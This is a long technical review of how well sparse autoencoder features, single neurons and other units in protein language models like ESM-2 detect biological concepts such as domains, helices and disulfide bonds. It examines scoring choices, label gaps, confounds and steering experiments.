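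Many of the features that Adams and colleagues found are specific to one protein family. They called a feature family-specific if its activation could predict, with an F1 score above 0.7, whether a protein belonged to the family. One such feature is highly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. Other features are more general, including one that is active on disordered regions across many families.

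Family-specific features fit the superposition argument well because there are thousands of protein families and each protein belongs to very few of them. These features may also be useful to the model, since a protein's family narrows down what its hidden residues could be. But a family-specific feature is weak evidence that ESM-2 represents the structure the feature marks. The beta-lactamase feature, for example, could be responding to a familiar stretch of sequence that happens to form a helix.

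*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* goes beyond matching SAE features to labels by comparing the features on normal proteins and on versions with one amino acid changed. Proteins lost more function in laboratory experiments when a mutation silenced a concept's feature at more positions, even though the SAEs were trained without any experimental results. But a damaging mutation probably changes many of the model's activations, so a fair test would compare the features with the overall change in the residues' vectors.

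### The problem of having more chances

An SAE with 10,240 directions has many more chances than 320 neurons to match a concept by luck. We can estimate how much this helps in an idealised layer of 320 components with equal noise in every direction. If a full-layer probe can detect a concept with an AUC of 0.99, the best of 320 random directions would have an AUC of about 0.65, and the best of 10,240 would have about 0.69.

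Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 320 directions, which makes random directions much better. If only 20 dimensions mattered, the two figures would be about 0.92 and 0.96. The extra chances still add only 0.04, so they probably don't explain most of the increase from 15 concepts to 143. But a match requires an F1 above 0.5, so a small improvement could lift a number of concepts above that threshold.

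The larger worry is that random directions can do so well. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues that trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The shuffled-weight control doesn't address this, because the shuffled model has no complex concepts for any direction to match. Simon and Zou's comparison also needs a control that uses random directions in the trained model.

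### One concept, many features

SAEs also tend to split concepts into narrower ones. Suppose two kinds of kinase have directions 30 degrees apart, both of length 1. A dictionary with a single direction halfway between them reconstructs each with a squared error of sin²(15°) = 0.067, and the penalty is λ·cos(15°) = 0.966λ. A dictionary with two directions has no error and a penalty of λ. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, which affects both equally, the second dictionary is better whenever

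λ < 0.067 + 0.966λ,

which is true for any λ below about 2. At that point, the penalty would switch the features off entirely. An SAE will therefore split the concept if it has room in the dictionary, and it can go on splitting as long as there are differences to exploit.

This is a good explanation for why Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when they made the dictionary larger or allowed fewer features to be active at once. A count such as 2,548 therefore partly reflects the SAE's settings and shouldn't be read as the number of concepts in the model.

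Splitting can also make a general concept look less well represented than it is. Adams and colleagues found several features for helices, such as one for the beginnings of helices and another for buried helices. A general feature can also stay inactive where a more specific one has replaced it, which researchers call absorption. If this happened with the beta-lactamase feature, a helix feature would appear to miss a helix that the model represents well.

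*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tries a partial remedy on ESM-2 3B, the model that contains component 1542. It uses Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange features in nested groups. The first few features have to give a good reconstruction by themselves, and larger groups then add detail. This encourages the SAE to keep general concepts as well as specific ones.

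Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries, since many ways of dividing up the concepts have almost the same loss. Shi and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of SAEs. It affects how to read the InterPLM results, because Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer, with different settings, and kept the one whose features best matched the concepts. They confirmed its matches on separate proteins, so the matches are real, but the counts are for the best of the 20 dictionaries rather than a typical one. They tried only six settings per layer for the shuffled model, but this can hardly explain a difference between 143 concepts and none.

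### Features that mix concepts

The objection that neurons mix concepts can also apply to SAE features. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) call this mixing semantic entanglement in *ProtSAE*. They trained several kinds of SAE on ESM-2 15B and tested how well a linear probe could predict proteins' functions from the features. The table compares probes on some of these SAEs' features with a linear probe on the model's original activations. Fmax is the best F score at any cut-off, and the results are averages over three sets of labels.

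| Method | Fmax | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE with a penalty | 0.421 | 0.511 |
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on the original activations | 0.537 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.797 |

The standard SAEs lose a lot of information about function, and one of them has an AUC barely above chance. In Adams and colleagues' results, by contrast, probes on SAE features did about as well as probes on the original activations. The difference may come from the tasks. Adams and colleagues predicted properties such as secondary structure and heat stability, while Liu and colleagues predicted a large number of specific functions, many of which are probably rare. Training an SAE is unlikely to produce a feature for something that hardly affects the average reconstruction error.

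ProtSAE does better because it reserves some features for named concepts and trains them with labels. Part of the network learns to predict each concept from the activations, and the SAE has to use the same directions for its reserved features. That part is essentially a linear probe, so it isn't surprising that ProtSAE performs about as well as one. This makes ProtSAE a practical tool for finding known concepts, but its results are little evidence of whether the model itself separates them, because the researchers chose the concepts in advance.

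The linear probe's score supports the view that concepts are directions, because it shows that the layer has a usable direction for many functions even when an ordinary SAE doesn't find it. Splitting, instability and entanglement are reasons to doubt that SAEs find the right set of directions, but they don't support the single-neuron view, which would need its own evidence.

### Concepts that may not be directions

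Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction at all. The forum post *Weird features in protein LLMs* compares the vectors of residues along a helix in another protein model and finds a repeating pattern in which residues seven positions apart have similar vectors. A helix makes a full turn about every 3.6 residues, so these residues are roughly two turns apart and face the same side. The post argues that the model represents a helix by this whole pattern rather than by one linear feature.

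An SAE would probably divide such a pattern into several features, each active at certain points of the turn. Each feature could be easy to interpret, but none would mean "helix", and a researcher would have to find them all to see the pattern. A linear probe could still predict helices well by adding the features together. Researchers could tell a repeating pattern from a single direction by removing the direction the probe uses and checking whether the vectors of helix residues still form a cycle.

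## Whether the verdict depends on the units and scores compared

In InterPLM's tests on ESM-2 8M, neurons matched 15 concepts and SAE features matched 143. But when Hinjos and Urcelay tested the same SAE features on the same model with a different score, feed-forward neurons did better than the SAE features. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study turned a unit's values into a score, which units it included, and which residues it used as negatives.

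### Turning activations into yes or no

Computing F1 requires a yes or no for every residue, so Simon and Zou had to choose thresholds. They divided each SAE feature's activations by its largest activation in 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, which put them on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a residue as "on" if its value was above the threshold, tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept the one with the best F1.

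Embedding components can be negative, so neuron values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The same five thresholds work much less well on these values. An SAE feature is exactly 0 on most residues, so a threshold of 0 picks out the residues where it is active. For a rescaled neuron, that threshold picks out every residue except those where the neuron is at its minimum.

Suppose a component's values follow a bell curve over 17 million residues, roughly the number in 50,000 proteins. Its lowest and highest values will be about 5.3 standard deviations from the average.

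| Threshold | Distance from the average, in standard deviations | Residues counted as on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | All |
| 0.15 | −3.7 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.07% |

Detecting a domain that covers 1% of residues would require a threshold near 0.72, which flags about 1% of residues, but the nearest available thresholds flag 14% and 0.07%. One extreme value can make this worse. If a single residue had a value 50 standard deviations above the average, the 0.15 threshold would rise to 3 standard deviations above the average, and the three higher thresholds would flag only that residue.

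The method also counts a unit as on only when its value is high. This suits SAE features, which are never negative, but an embedding component can mark a concept just as well with unusually low values. *Induction Meets Biology* allows for this in its scoring of feed-forward neurons by using 1 minus the AUC when a neuron's values are mostly negative on the residues with a concept.

If neurons are equally likely to mark a concept with high or low values, Simon and Zou's method would miss about half of the matching neurons. The best layer would then have about 92 matching neurons instead of 46, or 29% of its 320 neurons, compared with 25% of the SAE features. This is only a guess, but Simon and Zou could easily check it by also testing a sign-flipped copy of every neuron.

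### Recall per domain

One SAE feature is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It is active on nothing else in the test set, so its precision is perfect. But the recombinase domain is hundreds of residues long, and the feature flags only 1.1% of them, so its ordinary F1 is 0.02.

Simon and Zou thought this was too harsh because the feature identifies the domain every time. They therefore calculate recall by counting the domains found, but still calculate precision by counting residues. This raises the feature's recall from 0.011 to 1, and its F1 also rises to 1.

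Counting a domain as found when a unit activates on any of its residues is reasonable if we want to know whether the unit recognises the domain, but it makes high recall very easy to achieve for long domains. A unit that activated at random on 10% of residues would find practically every domain of 100 residues. For a unit that finds every domain, F1 is above 0.5 whenever precision is above one third, so the score depends almost entirely on precision. SAEs tend to have high precision because their training encourages features that are active on few residues. A neuron that responds broadly also gets high recall, but every residue it flags outside the domain lowers its precision.

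AUC has the opposite effect, giving low scores to features that are active on only a few of a domain's residues. The tyrosine recombinase feature is 0 on almost 99% of the domain's residues, so these tie with the negatives. Its AUC is therefore about 0.51, barely better than guessing, although its F1 is perfect by Simon and Zou's method.

The comparison also depends on what we count. SAE features are more likely than neurons to match some concept (25% versus 14%), but neurons cover over three times as many different concepts per unit. The second measure favors neurons because there are fewer of them, and each additional unit is less likely to match a new concept. A fairer comparison would count the concepts matched by 320 randomly chosen SAE features.

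SAE features don't always beat neurons by much on the same F1 score. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the score on Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures and isn't a language model. Its trunk processes the sequence, and its diffusion module generates the atom positions. The best single SAE feature beat the best neuron by only about 0.03 in the trunk and lost by about 0.01 in the diffusion module.

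The SAEs in that study had only 2,048 features, so they had less room for narrow concepts than Simon and Zou's. But they identified amino acids much better than neurons did, with an F1 of about 0.86 in the trunk compared with 0.36 for the best neurons.

### The same features scored by AUC

Hinjos and Urcelay compared SAE features with feed-forward neurons and embedding components on 110 Swiss-Prot concepts, using the SAEs that Simon and Zou released for layer 4 of ESM-2 8M and layer 18 of ESM-2 650M. For each concept, they chose the best single unit on half of the proteins and measured its AUC on the other half, with negatives from the same proteins as the positives.

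| Unit | Units per layer, 8M | Mean AUC, 8M | Units per layer, 650M | Mean AUC, 650M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding components | 320 | 0.833 | 1,280 | 0.872 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 1,280 | 0.877 | 5,120 | 0.850 |
| SAE features | 10,240 | 0.845 | 10,240 | 0.872 |

Each average has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02. In the smaller model, feed-forward neurons, which Simon and Zou didn't test, have the highest average, as we might expect from the argument that their nonlinearity makes their axes special. In the larger model, embedding components tie with SAE features, although there are only an eighth as many components as features.

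The drop for feed-forward neurons in the 650M model may come from testing only one layer. One layer contains 17% of the feed-forward neurons in the 8M model but 3% of those in the 650M model. If a neuron in layer 12 detects kinases, testing the neurons in layer 18 would miss it, even though its output could still be in the residual stream there. Testing the feed-forward neurons in every layer would show whether the larger model really has worse ones.

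Results in text models are similar. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the single-unit test on two Llama models with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising baseball players. Average AUCs in the two models were 0.79 and 0.82 for feed-forward neurons, 0.70 and 0.76 for SAE features, and 0.77 in both for the layer's output components.

The order changes when the target is a property of the whole protein. Hinjos and Urcelay tested ten such properties, including average hydrophobicity and net charge. They averaged each unit's value over the protein and measured the rank correlation between that average and the property, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

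| Unit | Mean rank correlation, 8M | Mean rank correlation, 650M |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding components | 0.478 | 0.373 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| SAE features | 0.602 | 0.569 |

In the 650M model, the best SAE feature's correlation ranges from 0.43 to 0.80 depending on the property, and the best component's ranges from 0.23 to 0.49.

Most of the ten properties depend mainly on how much of each amino acid the protein contains. If an SAE feature is active on one amino acid, its average over the protein measures that amino acid's share. This could explain why SAE features do so well here, since they also identified amino acids well in Boltz-1.

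### What the averages hide

Domains, motifs and similar regions make up 92 of the 110 concepts, so they largely determine the averages. In the 650M model, embedding components have a higher mean AUC than SAE features on these regions (0.895 compared with 0.879), but a lower one on the nine chemical concepts, such as disulfide bonds and phosphorylated residues (0.755 compared with 0.944). Weighting Hinjos and Urcelay's five categories equally would turn the overall tie in this model into a small lead for SAE features, about 0.81 to 0.79.

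Individual concepts differ even more. The table gives the AUC of the best unit of each kind.

| Concept | Component, 8M | Feed-forward, 8M | SAE, 8M | Component, 650M | Feed-forward, 650M | SAE, 650M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein kinase domain | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.930 | 0.786 |
| Disordered region | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.778 | 0.682 |
| N-linked glycosylation | 0.925 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.736 | 0.701 | 0.976 |
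| Helix | 0.624 | 0.692 | 0.615 | 0.601 | 0.638 | 0.553 |

Kinase domains and disordered regions support the single-neuron view. One component of the 650M model ranks kinase residues above other residues of the same proteins 98% of the time, while the best SAE feature does so 79% of the time. Feature splitting may explain the SAE's lower score, since a feature that covers only part of a kinase domain can't rank the whole domain well.

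The disorder result for the 8M model is also better than the AUC of about 0.71 estimated earlier for component 1542 of the 3B model. The two tests used different labels and negatives, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model represents disorder more clearly.

The SAE's AUCs of 0.985 and 0.976 for N-linked glycosylation, the attachment of a sugar to asparagine, are little evidence that it detects glycosylation. About 4% of residues are asparagine, so a unit that only recognised asparagine would have an AUC of about 0.98, because it would rank every glycosylated residue above all the other amino acids and tie it with the remaining asparagines. The components' AUC of 0.736 in the larger model suggests that none of them cleanly identifies asparagine at that layer.

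Hinjos and Urcelay left amino acid identity out of their concepts, but it probably still has a large influence on the chemical category. Restricting the negatives to asparagines that are not glycosylated would remove this influence from the glycosylation test.

### Gaps and overlaps in the labels

The poor scores for helices come partly from the labels. Swiss-Prot marks a helix only where there is experimental evidence, so many real helices are unlabelled. Jedryszek and colleagues scored helix probes on Boltz-1's activations against two sets of labels. The F1 was 0.85 with labels calculated for every residue from predicted structures, but only 0.41 with Swiss-Prot labels. Of the residues that were false positives under the Swiss-Prot labels, 90% were in helices in the predicted structures.

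A good helix detector would fall below Simon and Zou's cut-off of 0.5 on the second score. They tested helices and strands, but neither is among the 143 concepts their SAE features matched.

Missing labels also lower AUC, though less severely. If a share m of the negatives really have the concept, and these are otherwise typical, then

measured AUC = (1 − m) × true AUC + m × 0.5.

In Jedryszek and colleagues' data, 36% of the residues without a Swiss-Prot structure label were in helices. At that rate (m = 0.36), even a perfect helix detector would have an AUC of only 0.82. Missing labels are probably a smaller problem in Hinjos and Urcelay's test, because a protein with some helix labels usually has a known structure from which its other helices were also labeled.

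Numbered labels cause a different problem. When a protein has several zinc fingers, Swiss-Prot labels them "C2H2-type 1", "C2H2-type 2" and so on, and Hinjos and Urcelay treat each numbered label as a separate concept. A neuron that detects zinc fingers perfectly will respond to all of them, so when it is scored against one label, its responses to the other fingers count as errors.

In a 500-residue protein with eight zinc fingers of 28 residues each, a perfect zinc finger detector would have an AUC of only 0.79 for the first finger, because it would also detect the other seven. In the 8M model, the best component scores 0.930 for zinc fingers labeled without a number, but between 0.77 and 0.83 for those numbered 1 to 4. An SAE feature that Hinjos and Urcelay chose for a separate experiment had an F1 of 0.907 when all the C2H2 labels counted as one concept. C2H2 fingers don't appear by name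 among Simon and Zou's 143 matched concepts, possibly because of the numbering.

These problems affect neurons and SAE features alike, so they don't explain why the two studies rank them differently. But they are a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a unit is uninformative.

### Ranking well and detecting poorly

A neuron can have a high AUC and a low F1 because any given concept is absent from most residues. Suppose 100 of 10,000 residues are in a domain, and a neuron's value is above some threshold on 90% of them and on 10% of the other residues. It correctly flags 90 residues and wrongly flags 990, so its precision is 8% and its F1 is 0.15. If its values follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, its AUC is still about 0.97.

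A higher threshold would improve this neuron's F1, to about 0.50 at the best threshold, because the residues with the highest values would mostly be in the domain. It would not help a neuron whose highest values belong to another concept.

Suppose a second neuron has a value of 5 on the 100 domain residues, 8 on 1,000 residues in membrane segments, and 0 on the rest. Any threshold low enough to include the domain residues also includes all 1,000 membrane residues. Suppose, by comparison, that an SAE feature is active on only ten residues, all in the domain, with at least one in each copy of the domain.

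| Unit | AUC | F1 per residue | F1 with recall per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with two concepts | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Narrow SAE feature | 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The neuron scores far higher than the SAE feature on AUC. The two are about equal on ordinary F1, and the SAE feature gets a perfect score on Simon and Zou's version of F1.

The same seems to happen with real concepts. The next table combines Hinjos and Urcelay's AUCs for layer 4 of ESM-2 8M with Simon and Zou's lists of concepts for which at least one unit in any layer had an F1 above 0.5.

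| Domain | AUC, best component | AUC, best SAE feature | A component matches by F1 | An SAE feature matches by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZIP | 0.966 | 0.936 | No | Yes |
| PDZ | 0.925 | 0.908 | No | Yes |
| bHLH | 0.883 | 0.849 | No | Yes |
| Protein kinase | 0.962 | 0.934 | Yes | Yes |
| F-box | 0.906 | 0.967 | Yes | Yes |

For bZIP, PDZ and bHLH domains, the best component ranks residues better than the best SAE feature, but only SAE features pass the F1 test. The component probably has high values on many other residues.

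This comparison relies on two studies that used different proteins and negative examples. Hinjos and Urcelay didn't calculate Simon and Zou's F1 for all 110 concepts, so they say they can't claim their ranking would hold under that score. Computing both scores for every unit on the same proteins would settle most of the disagreement.

For now, the better score depends on the purpose. A biologist searching a database for a domain using one number needs high precision, so F1 is more relevant. For finding out whether a neuron carries information about a domain, AUC is better because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common the domain is. The results suggest that many neurons carry a lot of information about a concept, but few detect one cleanly.

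### Negatives from the same proteins

The choice of negative examples probably matters as much as the choice of score. Hinjos and Urcelay take negatives from the same protein as the positives, which helps rule out units that only detect a protein family but leaves out how units behave in other proteins.

The neuron in the made-up example responds more strongly to membrane segments than to its domain. If proteins with the domain never have membrane segments, the negatives won't include any, and the neuron's AUC rises from 0.90 to 1.00. The test can therefore show that a neuron is selective within a set of proteins, but not that it has only one role. Simon and Zou scored units on 25,000 proteins of all kinds, so their precision counts responses in other proteins.

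Same-protein negatives also make a concept much more common among the residues scored. A 100-residue domain may be 25% of the residues in the proteins that contain it, but only 1% of those in the whole database. A neuron that flags 90% of the domain's residues and 10% of all others has an F1 of 0.82 at 25%, but 0.15 at 1%. A neuron could therefore be good at locating a domain in a protein known to have one, but poor at finding which proteins have it.

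Researchers could report separate results for negatives from the same proteins and negatives from all proteins. A large gap between the two would be a direct sign that the neuron has other roles.

### How much the number of candidates matters

SAEs have many more features than a layer has neurons, which helps them in two ways. The first is that with more features, one is more likely to match a concept by chance. Both main studies address this by checking the chosen units on new proteins.

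Jedryszek and colleagues didn't hold out proteins for their single-unit scores, so they estimated the effect of luck. They shifted each protein's labels along the chain, which keeps the domains' lengths but puts the domains in the wrong places, and repeated the search for the best unit. The F1 left after subtracting this chance score is the real signal. In some cases, mostly involving rare concepts, an SAE feature had beaten a full probe. The subtraction removed most of the features' advantage on those rare concepts.

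The second way gives a real improvement that holds on new proteins, because the best of many directions is likely to be closer to the concept's direction than the best of a few. In the idealised layer described earlier, where only 20 dimensions matter, the best of 1,280 random directions would have an AUC of about 0.94, halfway between the figures for 320 and 10,240 directions.

This makes the feed-forward neurons' lead in the 8M model more impressive, since there are an eighth as many of them as SAE features. Their lead would probably be larger if there were equal numbers of each. The tie between embedding components and SAE features in the 650M model is more impressive for the same reason.

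Hinjos and Urcelay's shortlist of 512 units reduces the difference somewhat. In the 8M model, the shortlist includes all the components, 40% of the feed-forward neurons and 5% of the SAE features. It ranks units by the gap between their average activations without adjusting for how much their values vary, so it could leave out a good feature with small activations.

### Meta-neurons

The best units in Hinjos and Urcelay's study are meta-neurons, which aren't part of ESM-2. Hinjos and Urcelay trained a second network to model ESM-2's activations, using a method that Luo and colleagues had developed for text models. They treated this network's hidden units, the meta-neurons, as candidates alongside ESM-2's own neurons.

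The second network is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Training takes a residue's vector h from ESM-2, draws a vector of random noise ε and a noise level t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

hₜ = (1 − t)h + tε.

The network receives hₜ and t, and learns to predict ε − h, the direction from the real vector to the noise. To do this well, it must learn which vectors ESM-2 normally produces. For example, if a noisy vector probably came from a zinc finger, the network can predict better by using what zinc finger vectors have in common. A hidden unit that recognises zinc finger vectors would therefore be useful, although the training uses no labels and no sparsity penalty on activations.

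The best meta-neurons have the highest mean AUC of the units compared, at 0.903 in the 8M model and 0.932 in the 650M model. In the 8M model, they outscore SAE features on 104 of the 110 concepts, feed-forward neurons on 92 and embedding components on 106. In the 650M model, the corresponding counts are 105, 109 and 102. Their advantage is less consistent on the ten whole-protein properties, where their mean correlation is 0.669 in the 8M model but 0.555 in the 650M model, slightly below the SAE's 0.569.

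Meta-neurons also have by far the most candidates. The diffusion model has 24 blocks, each with four times as many hidden units as ESM-2 has embedding components, and Hinjos and Urcelay read these units at three noise levels. This gives 92,160 candidates for the 8M model. In the idealised layer, the best of 92,160 random directions would have an AUC of about 0.97, only 0.01 above the best of 10,240. The meta-neurons' actual lead over SAE features is 0.058, so the number of candidates probably explains only a small part of it.

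Meta-neurons aren't evidence that ESM-2 has single neurons for concepts, because each one can combine information from the whole vector nonlinearly over many layers. This makes a meta-neuron closer to an unusually flexible probe trained without labels.

Hinjos and Urcelay ran two tests of whether the meta-neurons contain information that the SAE features lack, using the concepts on which meta-neurons had outperformed SAE features. In the first, they predicted each of these meta-neurons' activations from a weighted sum of all 10,240 SAE features. For the median meta-neuron, this explained 76% of the variance in the 8M model and 73% in the 650M model, so most of what a typical meta-neuron measures is also available from the SAE.

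The second test measured how many SAE features it took to match the meta-neuron's AUC, using probes trained on 2, 5, 10 and 20 features together.

| SAE features needed | Concepts, 8M | Concepts, 650M |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| More than 20 | 10 | 4 |

Up to 20 features were enough for 94 of 104 concepts in the 8M model and 101 of 105 in the 650M model. Most of the remaining probes fell short by less than 0.01. The largest gap was 0.171, for residues that accept a proton in an enzyme's active site, but that concept didn't have the largest gap in the other model. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that meta-neurons mainly concentrate information that the SAE spreads over several features.

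The feature counts in the table are probably higher than necessary, because the probes used the features with the largest average gaps, which may overlap, rather than those that work best together. Kinase domains needed 5 features in the 8M model and 10 in the 650M model. Disordered regions needed 10 in both, and beta strands needed 20.

A low single-unit score for an SAE can therefore simply mean that the SAE has divided the concept among several features. The same could be true of neurons, but Hinjos and Urcelay ran the joint probe only on SAE features. Running it on 2, 5, 10 and 20 embedding components or feed-forward neurons would show how many neurons it takes to match a meta-neuron, for 110 concepts rather than only the death domain.

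## Whether the model uses what a probe finds in a neuron

The scores so far mostly measure how well one can predict a concept from ESM-2's activations. ESM-2 is trained to fill in hidden residues, and it may not use the information a probe finds to do this.

Three claims about a neuron are easy to confuse. A neuron correlates with disulfide bonds if its values tend to be higher on bonded cysteines than on other residues. The bonds are decodable from the neuron if its values predict them in new proteins better than a simpler property does, such as whether a residue is a cysteine. The model relies on the neuron for disulfide bonds if changing the neuron's value changes the model's predictions for bonded cysteines in particular.

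Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, studied models trained on artificial languages with known rules. They found that some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features correlated with properties of the input but had no causal effect on the model's computation.

### Good probes and good rankings

Researchers often use a probe to choose the important neurons and then judge the choice with the same kind of probe. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two problems with this. First, a high score doesn't prove that the neurons were well chosen, because the probe may do well with almost any neurons. Second, even if the chosen neurons contain the information, the model may not use it.

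They studied M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT with 768 embedding components per layer, on 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages. They ranked the components in three ways. The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe, as Villegas Garcia did for the death domain. The Gaussian ranking assumes that each component's values follow a bell curve, and repeatedly adds the component that most improves a probe built on that assumption. The third ranking, Probeless, uses no probe and scores each component by the gap between its average values on, for example, singular and plural words, as Hinjos and Urcelay's shortlist does.

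Antverg and Belinkov then tested the linear and Gaussian probes with all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random ranking, for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse than random. In the others, one probe did better with neurons from a random or even a reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own top-ranked neurons, so the scores depended more on the probe than on the neurons.

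With small sets of neurons, the linear probe also did better when the neurons were chosen by the Gaussian ranking than by its own. This makes it more likely that a different set of five components would predict the death domain better than the five with the largest weights.

### Control tasks

The Gaussian probe did well partly because it memorised words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. A control task assigns each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so it may have memorised the label for each word.

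This control doesn't transfer directly to proteins, because there are only 20 amino acids. A full-layer probe that can tell the amino acids apart could learn any random labelling of them almost perfectly, so every concept would have low selectivity. Giving random labels to three-residue fragments would be closer to the original control, since there are 8,000 possible fragments.

### Amino acids as a confound

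A more useful control for proteins measures how much of a score comes from amino acid identity. A neuron that only detected cysteine would have an AUC of about 0.99 for disulfide bonds, and one that only detected asparagine would do well on glycosylation.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes the same problem in text models, where a feature that correlates with reasoning may respond only to the wording that often accompanies reasoning.

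In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call their check on residue identity the protein version of a control task. They trained SAEs on the trunk of ESMFold, the part that turns ESM-2 3B's vectors into a structure. A language model labelled 5,595 features of the trunk's per-residue vectors and judged whether each reflected an amino acid or a biological concept.

Liu and colleagues compared these judgements with each feature's purity, roughly the share of its strongest activations that fall on one amino acid. The language model wasn't given this number. Average purity was 0.85 for features judged to reflect an amino acid and 0.45 for those judged to be structural, which suggests the judgements are reasonable. But 0.45 is high, since even the most common amino acid makes up only about a tenth of residues, so many of the structural features probably depend partly on amino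 acid type.

Purity can't show whether a neuron detects disulfide bonds or only cysteines, because a perfect detector of either has a purity of 1. A researcher has to compare bonded cysteines with free ones. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison between neighbouring strands that run in the same direction and those that run in opposite directions. They chose pairs of residues that were about equally far apart in both groups, so distance alone distinguished the groups with an AUC of only 0.511. The trunk's features for pairs of residues reached 0.965, which distance can't explain.

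Another option is to hide a residue's amino acid before recording the activations at that position. The vector then contains only information the model derives from the rest of the protein. This is also closer to the task ESM-2 was trained on.

### Related proteins and missing labels

If the training and test sets contain related proteins, a neuron that responds to one family can appear to encode a general concept. If 40% of the disordered residues in both sets come from one large family, a neuron active only on those residues will have an AUC for disorder of 0.70 in the test set, close to the estimate for component 1542, but only 0.50 on other families. A single-neuron probe has too few parameters to memorise the family, but choosing the best neuron on related proteins has the same effect.

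Grouping proteins by similarity before splitting the data prevents this if the concept occurs in unrelated families, as disorder, helices and binding sites do. Hinjos and Urcelay split the data by protein, which doesn't prevent it. Domains are harder to handle because the copies of a domain usually share an ancestor. This is true of the two proteins in Villegas Garcia's death domain test, and would be true of any other two proteins with that domain. The best available test for a domain uses proteins from distant branches of its family.

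Missing labels cause the opposite error, as they did for helices. Liu and colleagues ran their disulfide detector on 201 proteins that had no labels for functional sites. It flagged 1,121 cysteines, all of which would count as false positives when scored against the database. In the predicted structures, 594 of them (53%) have another cysteine close enough that the two could bond.

That 53% is only a rough estimate of the detector's precision. The cut-off of 6.5 Å between the two side chains' first carbon atoms is generous for a disulfide bond, and two cysteines that bind the same zinc ion can also be this close. The share of unflagged cysteines with a close partner would be a useful baseline.

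### Changing neurons in a text model

To find out which neurons M-BERT uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked components and looked at the words the model then predicted. They first set the components to zero. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 components in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and eventually punctuation.

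They then tried moving the components towards a different value of the attribute. To change singular to plural, for example, they replaced each chosen hⱼ with

hⱼ + αⱼ(average of hⱼ on plural words − average of hⱼ on singular words),

where αⱼ is 8 for the top-ranked component and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. They counted a change as successful only if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "prepared" doesn't.

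The table shows the results for grammatical gender in Spanish, using the 50 components in layer 2 with the highest Probeless scores.

| Change to the 50 components | Wrong predictions | Right word, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Moved towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

Shifting the components' values shows that they can affect gender in M-BERT, often without changing the word. A researcher who had only set them to zero would have concluded that M-BERT doesn't use them for gender.

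Probeless usually did worse than the other rankings in the probing tests, but it worked best here in most cases. For English tense in layer 12, Probeless's success rate levelled off at 46% with 30 components, while the Gaussian ranking needed 120 to reach 41%. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a layer encodes overlaps with the information the model uses but isn't identical to it.

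I think the conclusion is right, but the comparison between rankings is somewhat unfair. The intervention moves each component in proportion to the gap between its averages, and Probeless picks the components with the largest gaps, so the intervention makes larger changes with Probeless than with the same number of components from another ranking. The changes are also up to eight times the normal gap, so they show that M-BERT can respond to these components but don't show how much it depends on their ordinary variation.

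### Two attempts to generate zinc fingers

Two studies of ESM-2 8M tried to generate zinc fingers by increasing the activation of SAE features that detect them. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini had some success (*Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), but Hinjos and Urcelay never obtained a complete motif.

Villegas Garcia and Ansuini trained an SAE with 3,200 features on about 15,000 proteins, far fewer than the 5 million that Simon and Zou used. They linked a feature to a database label if its precision or recall was above 0.8, and chose features with high recall for zinc fingers. These features are active on most zinc finger residues, but could also be active on many others. In the thesis, Villegas Garcia mentions one feature that is active on zinc fingers, disulfide bonds and iron-sulfur binding sites, all of which typically involve cysteine.

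They steered the model much as Banerjee and colleagues did, replacing the chosen feature's activation z with a·z + b. They started from a random sequence of 22 to 60 residues, resampled every position in each of 100 rounds, and kept the sequence from the round in which the feature was most active. They did this once for each of 180 combinations of length, a and b, then used an online tool to search the resulting sequences for known zinc finger motifs and Pfam matches.

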